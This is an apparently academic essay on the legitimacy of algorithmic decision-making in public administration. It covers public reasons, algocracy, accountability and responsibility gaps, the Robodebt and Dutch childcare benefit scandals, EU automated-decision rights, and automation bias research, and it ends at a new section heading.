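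The first premise was false of Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system that sent debt notices to people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. According to the philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the system averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. Averaging spreads a year's earnings evenly, so someone who worked for only half the year can appear to have been earning while unemployed. The problem was not complexity, since anyone can understand an average.

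The cleaner's score of 87 looks odd in light of the second premise. Her income at least bears on whether she was entitled to benefit, but the law doesn't take benefits away from people for moving house. The 12 points for her move could therefore only reflect how other people who moved had behaved, and without those points she would have kept her money. So a published rule can fail this premise as easily as an opaque model can. Statistical reasons seem much less objectionable when an office only uses them to choose which claims to check, since an investigation can still turn up facts about the person herself.

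The third premise draws on the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds, in Rost's summary, that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Lazar defends a similar requirement. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only the people it has picked, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. You can't check that the constable is genuine, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority. On his view, power is legitimate only if reasonably competent citizens can find out whether those who hold it are using it legitimately.

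### Officials are opaque too

Peters argues that human minds are opaque too. If so, the third premise might seem to condemn every decision by a public official. Lazar replies that the explanations he wants do not require access to an official's mind. Citizens need to know which procedure she followed, what evidence she used, what rationale she gave, whether she treated like cases alike, and whether she had the authority to decide. She can answer these questions without knowing what caused her suspicions.

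This reply preserves the premise but weakens the argument against AI, because an office can answer most of the same questions about an AI system. Lazar thinks the necessary explanations are technically possible. The reason for a particular output is the hardest to give, and people don't always give reasons for their decisions either. A border officer who compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph can say little more than that they match, so travellers lose no explanation if software takes over the comparison. But if an office used to tell claimants why it had stopped their benefit and can't once it uses a system, they lose an explanation.

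Patients accept treatments that work for reasons nobody understands, but Lazar thinks that three features of medicine set them apart from claimants asked to accept accurate decisions that nobody can explain. Researchers can measure whether a treatment works, patients often have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same result. The welfare office, by contrast, may never learn that it was wrong about the cleaner, she has little reason to trust it blindly, and it saves money when it stops paying her.

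If claimants could exploit an explanation, Lazar would let the office give it privately to the public's representatives, because the office owes its explanations mainly to the political community. He compares this to an army, which does not explain its decisions to the enemy but should explain them, through representatives, to the civilians it protects.

### When support becomes a decision

The fourth premise covers only decisions that a system determines. If the official reads all twelve of the cleaner's pages and writes to tell her which rule she broke and which document proves it, the argument does not apply, whatever the score was. But if the official would have let the payment continue had the score been 12, the reason in the letter, though respectable, did not decide the case.

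Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that US law requires agencies to give the true reasons for their actions and forbids them to invent plausible ones afterwards. The rule is difficult to enforce when an official sincerely believes she made up her own mind. An office could test whether the AI system's score influences decisions by hiding it from some officials and comparing their decisions with everyone else's.

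### Reasons for the system instead of the output

An office that can't explain a particular output may still have good reasons for using the system. Lazar accepts explanations of whole decision systems as well as of single decisions. Pamuk, whose *Beyond transparency* proposed system-level justifications, objects that Lazar judges systems mainly by legal and procedural standards. She points out that Britain's A-level algorithm met those standards, because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. The public still condemned it as unfair. Pamuk compares adopting a machine-learning system to changing the budget or welfare rules, since each creates winners and losers.

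Lazar distinguishes whether power is used for justified ends from whether it is used in the right way and by those with the right to use it. He could therefore say that in the A-level case the government used an authorised and lawful procedure to do something unfair. Pamuk's example is more convincing as a reason to hold a public debate before adopting a system than as proof that legal procedure has nothing to do with legitimacy.

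The cleaner would still need a reason in her own case. As a compromise, the office could adopt the system openly, for stated reasons, and let anyone the system decides against appeal to a body that gives reasons and does not use such a system. An appeal body that ran the same software would mostly repeat the first decision. This compromise answers much of the argument from public reasons, but only for people who appeal and can manage without the money while they wait. The office could spare them that wait without money by continuing to pay until the appeal body has decided.

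### The threat of algocracy

Each of these decisions might be acceptable on its own and still leave citizens with a government that they can't follow. This is the worry of John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He uses "algocracy" for a form of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so structure and limit what people can do within it. He does not mean that machines have seized power, and he intends the word to be neutral. He models his argument on Estlund's discussion of rule by experts:

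1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems leaves less room for both.
3. So reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of decision-making.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so very different products sit next to each other. Workers understand that the arrangement is meant to save space and time, but they can't find anything unless the algorithm plots their route. Danaher fears that public administration could end up the same way as officials add one system after another because each gets good results.

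Danaher argues that, at least where the state uses coercion, citizens need to know more than roughly what a system is for. They need not understand every detail, but they must be able to examine the factors that produce the results. He adds that treating the programmers as the real rulers would not solve the problem of legitimacy, because rule by experts has the same problem. In his view, the programmers may not understand the interactions between many systems either.

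Danaher's second premise should be judged against the procedures that AI systems replace. Few benefit claimants took part in writing the office's rules, and a 300-page staff manual was also hard to understand. A simple scoring rule on a public website could leave claimants better informed than before. The premise is more plausible for machine-learning systems that use one another's outputs, as when the housing office's system treated a note from the welfare office as evidence.

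Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense. If so, critics of algocracy need a different argument. That may be right about an imagined state governed by algorithms. But the real welfare office owes reasons to the cleaner whatever software it buys, so if opacity prevents it from giving them, the office has failed in its own duty.

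### What automation could improve

Danaher does not recommend dismantling these systems, because he thinks we would lose too much. For example, tax evasion takes money from public services, and agencies often lack the staff to spot connections between different sets of financial records. An algorithm can search these records continuously and recommend whom to audit.

Automation may also make procedures fairer. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that limiting officials' discretion protects minorities from the officials' unconscious biases. Zarsky also suggests that some unease about automation comes from a privileged majority who would rather deal with people biased in their favour. Danaher doesn't endorse Zarsky's argument, since developers can build bias into a system when they turn a task into code, but he thinks careful developers could reduce that bias.

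The first premise of the public-reasons argument gives this case some support. If 40 officials each apply their own version of a rule Parliament chose, most claimants will not have their claims decided by Parliament's rule. An official's dislike of the cleaner's accent can also lead him to find her letter unconvincing, whereas the scoring rule does not use accent as an input. Caputo notes evidence that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions.

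### Lessons from delegating to experts

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to people who know more than they do. Caputo looks for lessons in American administrative law, which governs agencies that have more expertise than Congress and may pursue their own aims. He asks whether AI systems should help govern AI, but the limits he describes would also suit the welfare office.

| Limit on a US agency | What the welfare office could do |
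|---|---|
| Congress must give it an "intelligible principle" to follow | Follow a law that states what the system is for and which mistakes matter most |
| Congress must be extremely explicit before it hands over a question of major importance | Ask Parliament for a specific vote before the system may stop payments |
| It must give its reasons and consider the whole record | Have someone read all twelve pages and write down what decided the case |
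| It must let people comment before it makes a rule | Publish a draft of the scoring rule and answer objections |

These limits partly make up for what the overseers do not know. Judges can check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave reasons, even if they can't tell whether its scientists were right. Public comment can also supply facts the experts lack. If the office had published its draft rule, a payroll clerk could have told it that some employers pay February's wages in March.

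The comparison has weaknesses. Courts can order an agency's officials to explain themselves, but an AI system's written reasons may not match the computation behind its output. Caputo hopes new ways of examining AI systems will eventually give overseers more insight into them than they have into human agencies. Rost notes that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because legislatures can monitor them, judge their performance, and take their powers back. Parliament could lose that last option without noticing. If the office dismisses most of its fraud officers once the system is running, too few will be left to do the work if Parliament later wants to switch the system off.

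Americans also have not settled how far to trust their agencies. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of the laws they administer. According to Caputo, the Court thought the doctrine left agencies with too much freedom and too little oversight.

### Decisions that nobody may delegate

Some decisions may be unsuitable for delegation however good the limits are. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue for a "non-delegable core" of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or contextual moral judgement that no one can fully specify in advance. They mention decisions about welfare, bail and child protection. They argue that a human must take part in making decisions in this core, and that supervising from a distance or reviewing the outputs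 afterwards is not enough.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues give a different reason, which would apply even to a system that decided extremely well. They hold that governing authority must pass through an unbroken chain from the people to a human who bears responsibility and whom others can punish, remove or overrule, so software can't be the last link. In their view, better software makes the problem worse because officials feel more pressure to defer to it.

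Engin and colleagues consider the objection that a second AI system could check the first, and reply that this makes the chain longer without ending it in a person. The strongest objection, in their view, is that AI systems can be more consistent than human bureaucracies and easier to inspect and contest. They accept that these are real gains, but reply that such gains improve what a system does without settling who answers for it.

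The remaining objection is that people wrote the rules, so decisions under those rules are already human decisions. Engin and colleagues reply that the decisions in the core are the ones nobody can specify in advance. When a system applies a principle in circumstances that the people who wrote it did not foresee, those people have not made the resulting decision.

This reply works well for part of the cleaner's case. Suppose the law excuses late reporting if a claimant had a "good reason". Parliament did not list every good reason, so somebody still has to decide whether hers is one. The reply works less well for coercive decisions that are easy to specify. A fine for driving at 50 where the limit is 30 is coercive because the state takes the driver's money, but the lawmaker can settle almost everything that matters in advance. If the non-delegable core excludes such fines, coercive power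 is not enough to put a decision in it. If the core includes them, the reply about unforeseen circumstances does not explain why.

Requiring a human to take part in the decision itself also rules out the compromise of automating the first decision and having people hear appeals. This seems right for a decision that nobody can undo, such as deporting someone to a country where she may be killed, because an appeal afterwards is useless. It is less obviously right for a benefit payment that the office could restore the same day, although even a short gap can be serious for someone whose rent is due. How quickly and completely the office can correct a mistake seems a better guide to when a human must take part than whether the office used coercive power.

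Engin and colleagues also apply the idea to patterns of decisions. A single choice by a social media company to remove a post may not matter much, but millions of such choices can narrow what the public is able to discuss. Requiring a human for each one would be absurd, so they want an institution that continuously monitors the pattern and has the power to correct it.

### Whether people accept the decision

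A minister might say that this question has little practical importance because most people are happy to let the system decide. Psychologists and political scientists can measure whether people regard a decision as legitimate, and AI tools can affect whether they do. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 online workers on "losers' consent" (whether people who don't get the outcome they wanted still accept it as fair). The topics were the minimum wage, race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should prefer domestic workers.

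The researchers randomly varied whether participants had a 45-minute voice interview with an AI system about their lives and views, and whether they used an interactive display. The display placed interviewees along a line according to how strongly a model predicted they would support a proposal, and let participants hear recordings of them describing their experiences. Every participant encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. The display increased participants' trust, their understanding of other people's views, and how legitimate they thought the decisions were, but it did not consistently make them more curious about the others or more willing to engage with them.

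In the experiment, the AI interviewed people, predicted their views and helped to present them, but the decision page reported a majority vote. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people accept decisions that AI makes. Nobody's wages depended on the result either, so it is a poor guide to how the cleaner would feel about losing her benefit.

It does illustrate why acceptance can differ from legitimacy, because the display made the decisions seem more legitimate without giving anyone a better right to make them. Somebody who values public reasons could say that hearing from the other side actually improved the process, and it may have. But a display with invented interviews might have raised the ratings just as much, and nobody would say that it had made the decisions more legitimate.

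According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state has de facto authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it, because many of them believe that it has a right to rule. Whether it has that right is a separate, moral question. For example, a dictator can be popular without having a right to rule, and citizens can resent a tax that their parliament had the right to impose.

Public acceptance of a system is worth measuring, since widespread anger may be the first sign that it treats people unfairly. But if 80 per cent of claimants said in a survey that they were content with the welfare office's decisions, many of them might be assuming that an official had read their file. The office would learn more if it explained how it makes decisions before asking.

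## Accountability: who answers for a decision an AI system shaped

The cleaner's third complaint is about who answers for stopping her payment. Suppose a software company built the fraud model, a ministry bought it, and an official at the welfare office followed its recommendation. Each can say that one of the others was responsible, and all three may be telling the truth.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

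Politicians use "accountability" for almost anything good in government, from openness to efficiency. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, proposed a narrower meaning so that researchers could check whether an official or agency is accountable. Under his definition, an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences.

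The cleaner's forum would probably be a tribunal, and the relationship can break down at any step.

| What Bovens requires | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An actor | The office answers for the decision | It blames the company, which blames the official |
| A forum | A tribunal hears the case | The cleaner misses the deadline to appeal |
| A duty to explain | The office justifies stopping the payment | It has only a score of 87 to offer |
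| Questions | The tribunal asks why moving house adds 12 points | The official doesn't know, and nobody from the company is there |
| Judgement | The tribunal decides whether the office acted lawfully | It rules on her payment and leaves the scoring rule alone |
| Consequences | The office repays her and changes the rule | It repays her and keeps the rule |

Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of facing them separates being answerable from merely providing information. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman often can't force an agency to act, but parliament can read the ombudsman's report and put pressure on the minister. If the office only publishes its model's error rates on a website, it is transparent but not accountable, because no one in particular has the job of questioning it.

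The office also answers to several forums that check different things. A tribunal asks whether it obeyed the law, an auditor whether it spent money well, and a parliamentary committee whether the policy is good. All three could be satisfied even if nobody asked whether the company tested the model on people with irregular wages.

The cleaner has only a small part in this. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) would give her a larger one. It holds that someone harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always belongs in the forum, with the power to demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party, which often has to act through the courts. Both changes would help people who never reach a tribunal, if somebody has kept the evidence. *Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that on Bovens's model any record can support accountability if it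 helps someone give an account to a forum. If a log records only that an official clicked "accept", a tribunal can use it to identify whom to call, but not to find out what she had read.

### Many hands

It was hard to find the responsible person long before AI. Bovens describes how policies cross many desks, and how officials add ideas of their own and leave before it becomes obvious that those ideas worked badly. This is the problem of many hands, and he lists four ways for a forum to deal with it:

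- Hold the organisation to account. The office repays the cleaner, and nobody has to work out who did what.
- Hold the person at the top to account. The minister answers to parliament for everything the office does.
- Hold any member to account for the whole. Bovens thinks this is rarely fair, since a clerk who typed in payroll data would answer for as much as the director.
- Hold each person to account for their own contribution. Bovens considers this the fairest way to assign blame, but somebody has to establish what each person did.

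The cleaner would do best with the first, because she mainly wants her money. But a fine on a public body comes out of public funds, and the people who chose the model may not notice it.

The software company complicates all four because it is outside the ministry's chain of command. The minister can order an official to appear before a committee, but the company may owe the ministry only what its contract requires. The ministry could deal with this before buying the model by requiring the company to give its test results to any tribunal that asks and to send someone who can explain them. If the ministry signs without such a clause, the resulting confusion over who is accountable has little to do with machine learning. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) makes the similar point that many systems without computers raise the same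 difficulties.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes a different problem, which would remain even if we knew exactly what everyone had done. He starts with ordinary objects. If you use a candle properly and burn your house down, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Learning machines, he thinks, don't fit this pattern:

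1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it.
2. She has that control only if she can predict how the machine will behave in normal use.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it follows, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do.
4. So neither of them has enough control.
5. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible.

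In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic, and one of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and somebody loses a lot of money. Lifts that learn by trial and error are bound to make errors, so the mistake isn't a defect in the usual sense. Matthias contrasts such machines with systems built from explicit rules, which people can inspect and correct. He doesn't think giving up learning machines is realistic.

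The third premise doesn't fit the welfare office's model very well. The model doesn't learn while in use, so the office can test each version before using it. Testing lets the office predict roughly how many honest people the model will flag, though not which ones. If the office knows that 94 of every 100 people flagged are honest and still stops their payments automatically, it has chosen to stop payments to honest people.

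Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She couldn't predict what it would do, but she is plainly to blame because she was negligent. Königs doesn't rule out gaps where nobody was at fault, but he says that people who worry about them have yet to specify when they occur. He also doubts that they would matter much.

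We can try to construct one for the office. Suppose the office tested the model thoroughly, and its officials investigate every flag before stopping a payment. An agent then summarises a claimant's documents in a misleading way that no test had revealed, and a careful official makes the wrong decision. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the office should still repay the claimant because a duty to compensate is distinct from blame, as Königs notes.

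Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the real difficulty is how many people are responsible. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that a person owes an answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she did everything she should have. The answer may be little more than an explanation of what happened and an apology. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, the engineers, testers, compliance officers and users may all owe one.

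Kiener admits that most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility. It also has a practical weakness, because if eleven people owe the cleaner an answer, each may leave it to the others. But his view is easier to combine with Matthias's than it looks, since Matthias is mostly concerned with when blame is fair, and a duty to answer can come with a job whether or not its holder did anything wrong. A ministry can decide who will answer for the model's mistakes before switching it on, so for the welfare office the gap looks mostly like a failure to assign duties.

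The duty to answer for a decision has to fall to someone who can carry it out. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, point out that doctors who lose control over a system may be unable to justify their decisions to patients, which is a problem even if nobody wants to blame them. One condition they describe for meaningful control is that at least one person understands what the system can really do and knows they are responsible for it. An official who knows only the system's score meets neither part of this condition.

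### When the nearest person takes the blame

When an automated system fails, people sometimes put too much of the blame on the nearest person, its human operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system at the operator's expense.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off the pumps that were supplying emergency cooling water, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish accepts that the operators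 made the accident worse, but objects that the public story left out the designers, managers and regulators who had created the conditions for their mistakes.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

A welfare official could easily end up in the same position. The Department for Work and Pensions calls its employees' decisions the ultimate safeguard against errors by its fraud model. If an employee has six minutes for each case and approves a bad referral, investigators will find her name on the decision. To judge her share of the blame, they would also need to know who set the time limit, what the screen displayed, and what happened to colleagues who rejected referrals.

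### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Until 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated many thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. A machine-learning model helped choose which applications officials examined. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had assessed risk partly by whether applicants were Dutch citizens. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials received no explanation of why the model had flagged someone.

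The model selected which families to examine, but a legal rule caused their financial ruin. The tax authority took the law to mean that parents who couldn't account for part of their childcare costs had to repay the entire benefit. A family that received €10,000 in a year and had failed to pay €200 of its own share could owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. Without the model, officials would have chosen different families, perhaps with less discrimination, but the rule would have ruined those families too.

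It took a long time for anyone to answer for these decisions. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet expressed a "deep feeling of shame" in its response of 15 January 2021 and resigned the same day, although the prime minister returned to lead the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because Dutch law gives state bodies immunity from prosecution, which Bovens had described in 2007.

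A second committee, the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, asked why it had happened. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind. The Dutch broadcaster EO reported that the committee held parliament jointly responsible for the victims' suffering because it had passed bad laws. The outgoing cabinet left the substantive reply to its successor, which sent it in December 2024, according to the cabinet's letter *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening* (2024).

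Even the number of victims is in dispute. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes a later report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation of €30,000 or more. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and the error delayed help for the real victims. If NRC is right, the true number could be nearer half the official figure.

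Compensation is unfinished. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that a foundation handling claims for further damages was settling about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to reach 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. The government had also promised to review the files of all children removed from victims' homes, but would not do so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. Eight days later, almost six years after the cabinet resigned, three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

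### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple averaging rather than machine learning. It spread the annual income recorded by the tax office evenly across the year and compared the result with what benefit recipients had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the next 13. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system could treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was unemployed. Before the scheme, staff had often responded to such a mismatch by making enquiries, for example with an employer. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

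The Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called the scheme "crude and cruel".

The commission's findings test Bovens's steps well, because several forums dealt with the scheme and failed to stop it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging had no proper basis in law, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. From 2017, members of a tribunal ruled in individual cases that such debts were unlawful. The department did not appeal, the rulings were not published, and the department kept sending the letters. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but departments misled it. The scheme ended only in November 2019,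 when the government faced a Federal Court case it could not win and conceded that the debt in that case was invalid.

Consequences came later still. The government agreed to refunds and A$112 million in compensation, which the court approved in 2021, and to a further A$475 million in 2025. In 2024 the public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

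Opacity in Matthias's sense played no part in this, because anyone can understand an average. People who received the letters often couldn't tell that their debt came from an average, because the government hadn't told them clearly. A law requiring explainable AI would have helped little, since government lawyers already understood the method well enough to advise against it. Opacity mattered more in the Dutch case, because officials couldn't see why the model had picked a family, but the all-or-nothing rule was not secret. The main problem in both countries was that the people who knew about the harm had no power to stop it, and officials who could have stopped it didn't know or didn't act.

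### What European law lets her demand

If the cleaner lived in the European Union, her best-known protection would be Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes that necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. In the first two cases she could insist on human intervention, give her side and contest the result, but a welfare office would normally rely on a law.

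The word "solely" seems to let the office avoid the rule by having an official click "accept", but the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have been left with a lender that couldn't explain the score and an agency that denied making the decision.

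The ruling deals with part of the many-hands problem. If the office draws strongly on a score the company calculates, the cleaner may have rights against the company too. But somebody has to prove how strongly the office relied on the score, and the office holds most of the evidence.

In February 2025, the court ruled in case C-203/22 on what a person can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness automatically. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims that its method is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then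 decides how much she may see. The office's letter about an income of £1,840 or less would largely meet this standard, although such a letter can help the person who receives it win her money back without helping her challenge the rule.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions made using high-risk systems, including those that public bodies use to grant or withdraw essential benefits. Someone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the body that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it still applies when an official signs off on the decision.

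The law was still changing in 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 depends on that classification, so a claimant may first have to argue that it already applies. The two court rulings interpret the GDPR's original wording, and the Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of that law. The change would mainly make it easier to automate decisions about contracts and would make little difference to a welfare office. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Unless a decision relies on sensitive data such as health records, a British office may generally automate it, provided the office informs people and lets them respond, reach a human and contest the outcome.

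A right to contest a decision depends on a working procedure for using it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) draws on earlier research to set out the parts of such a procedure. People need to receive the decision, learn that they can contest it, get an explanation and have a way to start a review. Someone must also have settled in advance who is accountable and what kind of review applies. Hirsbrunner and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the organisation that uses the system. That reverses the arrangement under Robodebt, and it matters most to people who lack the time, money or payslips to prove their innocence.

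### Individual redress or collective control

The cleaner could have all these rights and still live under a bad system. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, argues that holding individual decision-makers to account comes too late for people who have already suffered harm, and misses harms that no single decision causes. For example, when an American state withdrew an error-prone fraud-detection system, its social workers had already lost some of their skills, a harm that nobody can appeal against.

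He proposes two levels of democratic control. The weaker one covers only governments' own use of AI. It requires that citizens can find out which systems the state uses and why, that a specific law authorises each significant use, and that a body independent of the executive supervises it. He takes the idea for this body from the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen, who wanted a separate branch of government to audit and impeach officials. Taiwan adopted a version of it. For AI, such a body might restrict a system or switch it off.

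The stronger level would extend control to private companies and give a say to the people a system affects. A national citizens' assembly would set the broad purposes for which anyone may use AI, and other bodies would make binding rules for particular fields. The body for elderly care, for instance, might include representatives of residents, care workers and the people who run the homes.

Critics object that the public doesn't know enough about AI. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that people would choose values and purposes rather than accuracy metrics, and that they could question competing experts. Critics also worry that new bodies would take power from elected parliaments, and he replies that a statute could limit the purpose and duration of those bodies. He rejects the charge that control would stifle innovation, because nobody is asking the public to approve every technical decision. He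 concedes that some groups may be unwilling to take part, and that it is hard to identify exactly whom a system affects. The second problem seems to me more serious for the strong version, since whoever lists the affected groups will have considerable influence over the result.

The two scandals only partly support the weaker version. Robodebt would have failed the requirement for a specific law, because parliament had never authorised debts based on averages. An independent body that could suspend the scheme might have stopped it in 2017, if it could also compel departments to hand over their legal advice. In the Dutch case, however, an elected parliament had passed the laws behind the harsh policy. A citizens' assembly might have been more humane, or it might have shared the public's anger at the time about benefit fraud.

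A single claimant's lawsuit helped to end Robodebt after the political bodies had failed to do so. The tribunal rulings of 2017 could have ended it two years earlier if anyone outside the department had been collecting them. The law could require an office to send every decision it loses on appeal to an independent supervisor, and to stop using a rule once it has lost a set number of cases over it. The cleaner's appeal would then help protect the next person whose wages arrive late, even if that person never appeals.

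## Automation bias: what the experiments measure and find

It would be unfair to blame an official for approving a bad recommendation if hardly anyone in her place would have noticed that it was bad. Psychologists have run many experiments on how often people notice bad recommendations from automated systems. Automation bias is their term for the tendency to rely too much on automated output, even against contrary evidence.

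Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission means following wrong advice. The official makes one if she stops payment because the system flagged the cleaner's claim, although the employer's letter about the late wages is in the file. An error of omission means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The official would make one if she approved benefit for a child who doesn't exist, without looking for a birth certificate, because no warning appeared. An office rarely finds out about its omissions, since nobody goes back over claims the system didn't flag. Most of the recent experiments concern errors of commission.

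People can also trust a system too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it did better than humans overall.

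### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Counting how often people follow wrong advice is not enough to measure automation bias. The doctor who did best by always following a more accurate system made 80 mistakes per 1,000 scans that she would have avoided on her own, but the system saved her from more than twice as many. Anyone who looked only at those 80 cases would think she was dangerously credulous.

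To separate the harm from the benefit, an experimenter needs three groups working on the same cases, one with no advice, one with right advice and one with wrong advice. Suppose they get these results:

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No advice | 70% |
| Right advice | 90% |
| Wrong advice | 40% |

Right advice raises users' accuracy here from 70% to 90%, and wrong advice lowers it to 40%. Whether people should have the system therefore depends on how often it is right. If it is right in 90% of cases, its users will get 85% of their answers correct, which is much better than the 70% they would get without it. If it is right in only 60% of cases, they will get 70% correct, the same as without it.

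An experimenter who left out the group with no advice would find a 50-point gap between people given right advice and people given wrong advice, but could not tell how much of it came from the right advice helping and how much from the wrong advice hurting. If people without advice would have scored 40%, the wrong advice did no harm, and if they would have scored 90%, the right advice did no good.

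Even with all three groups, the 30 points measure harm, and the people harmed may have had good reasons to trust the system. Someone who is told that a system is well tested has reason to believe it, and the experimenter may have made the system err far more often than she implied. The case for bias is stronger if people had contrary evidence in front of them that they could understand, or if they followed a machine more readily than an equally reliable person.

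### From cockpits to clinics

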